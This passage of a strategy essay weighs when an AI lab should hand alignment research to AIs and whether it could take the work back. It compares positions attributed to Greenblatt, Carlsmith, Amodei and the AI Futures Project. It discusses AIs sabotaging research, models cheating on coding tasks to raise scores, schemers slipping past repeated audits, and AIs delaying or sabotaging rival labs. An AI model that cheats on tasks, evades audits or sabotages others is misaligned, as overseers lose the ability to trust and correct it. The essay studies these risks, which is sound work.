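Suppose there is a one in five chance that evidence of sabotage would make everyone slow down. In the first row, where not deferring is worth 0.2, this raises the expected value of withdrawing from 0.2 to about 0.3. Deferring is then better than waiting at any level of trust, including none. This has the strange implication that the laboratory should hand its research to AIs it knows are untrustworthy, in the hope of catching them sabotaging it.

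Nobody should accept this conclusion, because it assumes that a laboratory can only get the evidence by deferring. A laboratory can also look for sabotage while its AIs work under supervision, where a failure does much less harm. Automated research could help even if it never became good enough to solve alignment. As Carlsmith points out, it could produce evidence of how hard the problem is and so help motivate a response. The hope that a warning will create political will is therefore a reason to look hard for warnings before deferring.

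The events of 2026 suggest what such a warning might achieve. According to The Indian Express, Amodei's views hardened partly because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon supported his call to slow down, but the American and Chinese governments rejected it. Alberto compares the fearful industry to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, and the fearless governments to President Truman.

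So within two months the evidence had influenced the people who run the laboratories, but it had much less effect on the people who could make a slowdown binding. Sabotaged alignment research would be harder to explain to a politician than a break-in. A laboratory that reported such sabotage could reasonably hope to influence other American companies but would be rash to count on a law.

### Using AI to build the brakes

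AIs could also help make withdrawal feasible. Carlsmith suggests they could help develop monitoring devices for AI chips, inspection methods that protect companies' secrets, and better policies on exports and domestic regulation. They might also improve cyberattacks used to shut down dangerous projects, or take part in military enforcement, which he considers one of the scariest uses of AI.

A laboratory that doubts its AIs can still use them for much of the work of designing protections against them, because people can check that work without deferring to the AIs. If an AI designs a device that records how a chip is used, engineers can build a hundred and try to defeat them, and if it drafts a law, lawyers can read every line. Carlsmith also suggests that AIs may become good enough to help with coordination before they are good enough for alignment research, in which case people could use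 weaker AIs that are easier to supervise.

Carlsmith expects AI labour to help less with restraint than with technical alignment research, because people and institutions have to decide whether to slow down, and thousands of AI engineers can't make that decision for them. Work on restraint also has to start early. He says that a strategy of racing to the edge and promising to brake at the last moment invites justified scepticism, partly because of the momentum the race will have created.

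In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considers a different kind of help, which would come from the AIs themselves after people have deferred to them. The AIs could gain time by advocating policies, coordinating with foreign adversaries or even sabotaging them. He describes how much time they would need in terms of a "tax", the extra work of keeping AIs trustworthy as they become more capable. The tax could be negligible, or ten times the work that the gain in capability takes.

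Suppose the next gain in capability takes a month of research, and keeping the resulting AI trustworthy takes another month. If the AIs can delay rivals by a month, the laboratory's lead stays the same. If the safety work takes three months instead, the lead shrinks by two months. The AIs don't need to start with a large lead as long as they can delay rivals enough at each step.

AIs that can buy time make deference more attractive if it goes well, but no easier to undo. In the calculation, they increase V and leave w unchanged. A laboratory that has just found its AIs untrustworthy can't send them to negotiate with China. Greenblatt also worries that a company would ignore even trustworthy AIs' advice to slow down, or instruct them to go as fast as possible. He thinks some leaders would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of an AI takeover, to a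 20% chance of building it with no takeover risk.

### Deferring only where stopping is cheap

A laboratory could also defer only on tasks that people can easily take back. For a laboratory with a lasting lead, as in the bottom row of the table, catching 95% of failures instead of 70% lowers the trust it needs from 38% to 9%. Companies try new suppliers on the same reasoning, which works because mistakes are easy to notice and correct.

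Greenblatt similarly thinks that failures shouldn't delay deference much if people would certainly detect them and they would do no serious harm. People and AIs could work on the same problems in parallel for a while, and the laboratory could then decide whether deferring was worth the computing power.

But if people would notice nearly every mistake on a task, they can almost check the work themselves, so deferring to an AI on it is close to supervised use. The option to stop deferring is less helpful for the work that makes deference tempting. If an AI gives bad advice on how to align its successor, the laboratory may not find out until it has built and deployed the successor.

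Many small handoffs can also be hard to reverse together. A laboratory that could take back any one of thirty tasks within a week might not be able to take back all thirty at once, as it would have to if it discovered that its AIs were scheming. It would need to keep a list of everything it had handed over and occasionally estimate how long it would take to reverse it all.

### What Anthropic's bumpers need

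Anthropic's published bumpers strategy also relies on being able to correct mistakes. It deals with early AI systems that are about as capable as human experts, including the first ones that a laboratory might trust with alignment research. The company audits a model several times during training, for example by looking for signs of deception in its internal workings. If an audit finds a problem, researchers try to identify the cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary and try again. They repeat this until the model passes, or until it keeps failing in the same way and they have to change plans.

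Something like this has worked on a small scale. While training Claude 3.7, Anthropic found that unfinished versions were cheating on coding tasks to get higher scores, and partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

Much of the strategy doesn't require the laboratory to withdraw a model under competitive pressure. If an audit catches a problem before the laboratory starts using a new model, the laboratory only has to postpone an improvement, and its research continues with the previous model, as it does during a waiting period. The secondary bumpers monitor the model after it has started work, so if they find a problem, the laboratory has to withdraw an AI researcher it already depends on. A laboratory facing competition is therefore much more likely to act on what the bumpers find if they catch problems early.

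Anthropic acknowledges that aligning the model may be enormously slow and expensive, and that each correction may mean throwing away a large part of a costly training run. In that case, developers would still need a competitive and regulatory environment that gives them enough time, so the strategy does not remove the need for a lead over rivals or a slowdown.

Competition also affects what counts as a warning. Many findings will be ambiguous, and Anthropic says that judgments about them have to take account of what rivals are doing. It thinks investigating more risks, and more deeply, is prudent when others aren't already taking much greater ones. This is reasonable, and agrees with the earlier finding that a laboratory needs stronger evidence to withdraw while its rivals rush. But it also makes the bumpers easiest to override during a race.

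Repeated failures also make a later pass less reassuring. Suppose the audits together catch 90% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, a model that passes has a 9% chance of being misaligned. If nine in ten attempts do, the chance is 47%. A laboratory that fails several times in a row has learned that its training method usually goes wrong, so it should put less trust in the model that finally passes, though if it is short of time it will be tempted to feel relieved.

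Each round also favours models that happen to evade the tests. Anthropic thinks that with excellent versions of all its planned bumpers, a developer might be able to repeat the process thousands of times without weakening them much. With only two or three bumpers, a handful of rounds could let a dangerous model through. Building many independent tests also takes time, but a laboratory can build them before it needs them.

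Anthropic expects the bumpers to start failing once AIs reason much better than people, because those AIs might find ways around the tests that no human tester could foresee. By then it hopes to have trustworthy AIs that can do the research needed to find a better strategy. The bumpers are thus a way to reach the point of deferring more safely, but they would be much less useful for taking the work back from the more capable systems that follow.

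### Four positions on when to defer

Greenblatt, Carlsmith, Amodei and the AI Futures Project all expect AIs to do a great deal of alignment research, but they disagree about what should come first.

Greenblatt thinks that if people can't get any more time, deferring in a rush is probably the best strategy, though he doesn't argue for this in detail. The AIs should be only slightly more capable than the job requires, since more capable ones are more likely to scheme. If time is short enough, he can imagine deferring as a last resort even to AIs that are probably scheming. This resembles the first row of the table, where 8% was enough.

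The argument about withdrawal barely weakens this position because Greenblatt never relied on taking the work back from schemers. But it is hard to know that no time is available. In a race, each company can cite the other as proof that it has to hurry, and both could be wrong about that if the race is a stag hunt.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, wants to automate alignment research while "building the brakes", or preparing to slow down in case stronger evidence shows that this is necessary. Anthropic also wants laboratories, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) objects that a pause would be convenient for Anthropic because its billions in revenue would keep coming in.

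Of the four positions, this one depends most on the laboratory being able to withdraw without losing too much. If the brakes are ready when an alarm comes, the laboratory is in the second row. If they aren't, it has automated its research and is in the first or third. Carlsmith would rather have limits that apply again at each new level of capability than a single pause meant to solve the problem, and he would have automated alignment research continue meanwhile. He also accepts that the best decision may sometimes be to carry on despite a significant remaining risk.

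Amodei would slow progress without stopping it, and he wrote in his September essay that it "will still seem fast". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that his proposed waiting period, like Anthropic's own, would exempt safety work. A new model could therefore do alignment research from the first day.

The waiting period makes it easier to delay deferring on capabilities research, but does little to help a laboratory that has already deferred and wants to stop. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei is committed to the view that excellent operations and a moderate amount of caution can make the risks acceptable. If that view is right, laboratories would seldom need to stop deferring. If it is wrong, Amodei's plan gives them less to fall back on than Carlsmith's does, unless an agency uses its power to extend the waiting period or block training.

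The AI Futures Project wants to pause first, but it doesn't reject deference. In its Plan A scenario, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, developers would first build strong controls, with separately trained AIs monitoring one another. They would then use the pause to create AIs about as good as the best human experts and make them honest and cooperative. Vast numbers of these AIs, possibly thinking much faster than people, would work on alignment and try to develop systems that people could understand better or even prove safe.

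If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. This puts Plan A in the second row, where a laboratory can take the work back without losing a race and can wait until it has good reason to trust its AIs. It is the safest of the four ways to defer and the hardest to arrange. Kokotajlo doesn't expect people to solve these problems in time.

| Position | What comes before deference | What happens if the AIs prove untrustworthy |
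|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, when no time is left | As much testing as the time allows | Little hope of recovery if they are scheming |
| Carlsmith | Automation and brakes, built side by side | Everyone slows down, if the brakes are ready |
| Amodei | A slower pace and outside checks | An agency may extend the wait or block training |
| AI Futures Project | An international pause | The pause continues |

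Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project disagree less than the table suggests. Greenblatt describes what to do if nobody can gain more time, and Plan A recommends how governments could gain it. Someone could work for Plan A and still want Greenblatt's advice ready in case the plan fails. His reason for deferring is harder to reconcile with the reassurance that people can always stop, because a laboratory that defers for lack of time will seldom have time to reverse that decision.
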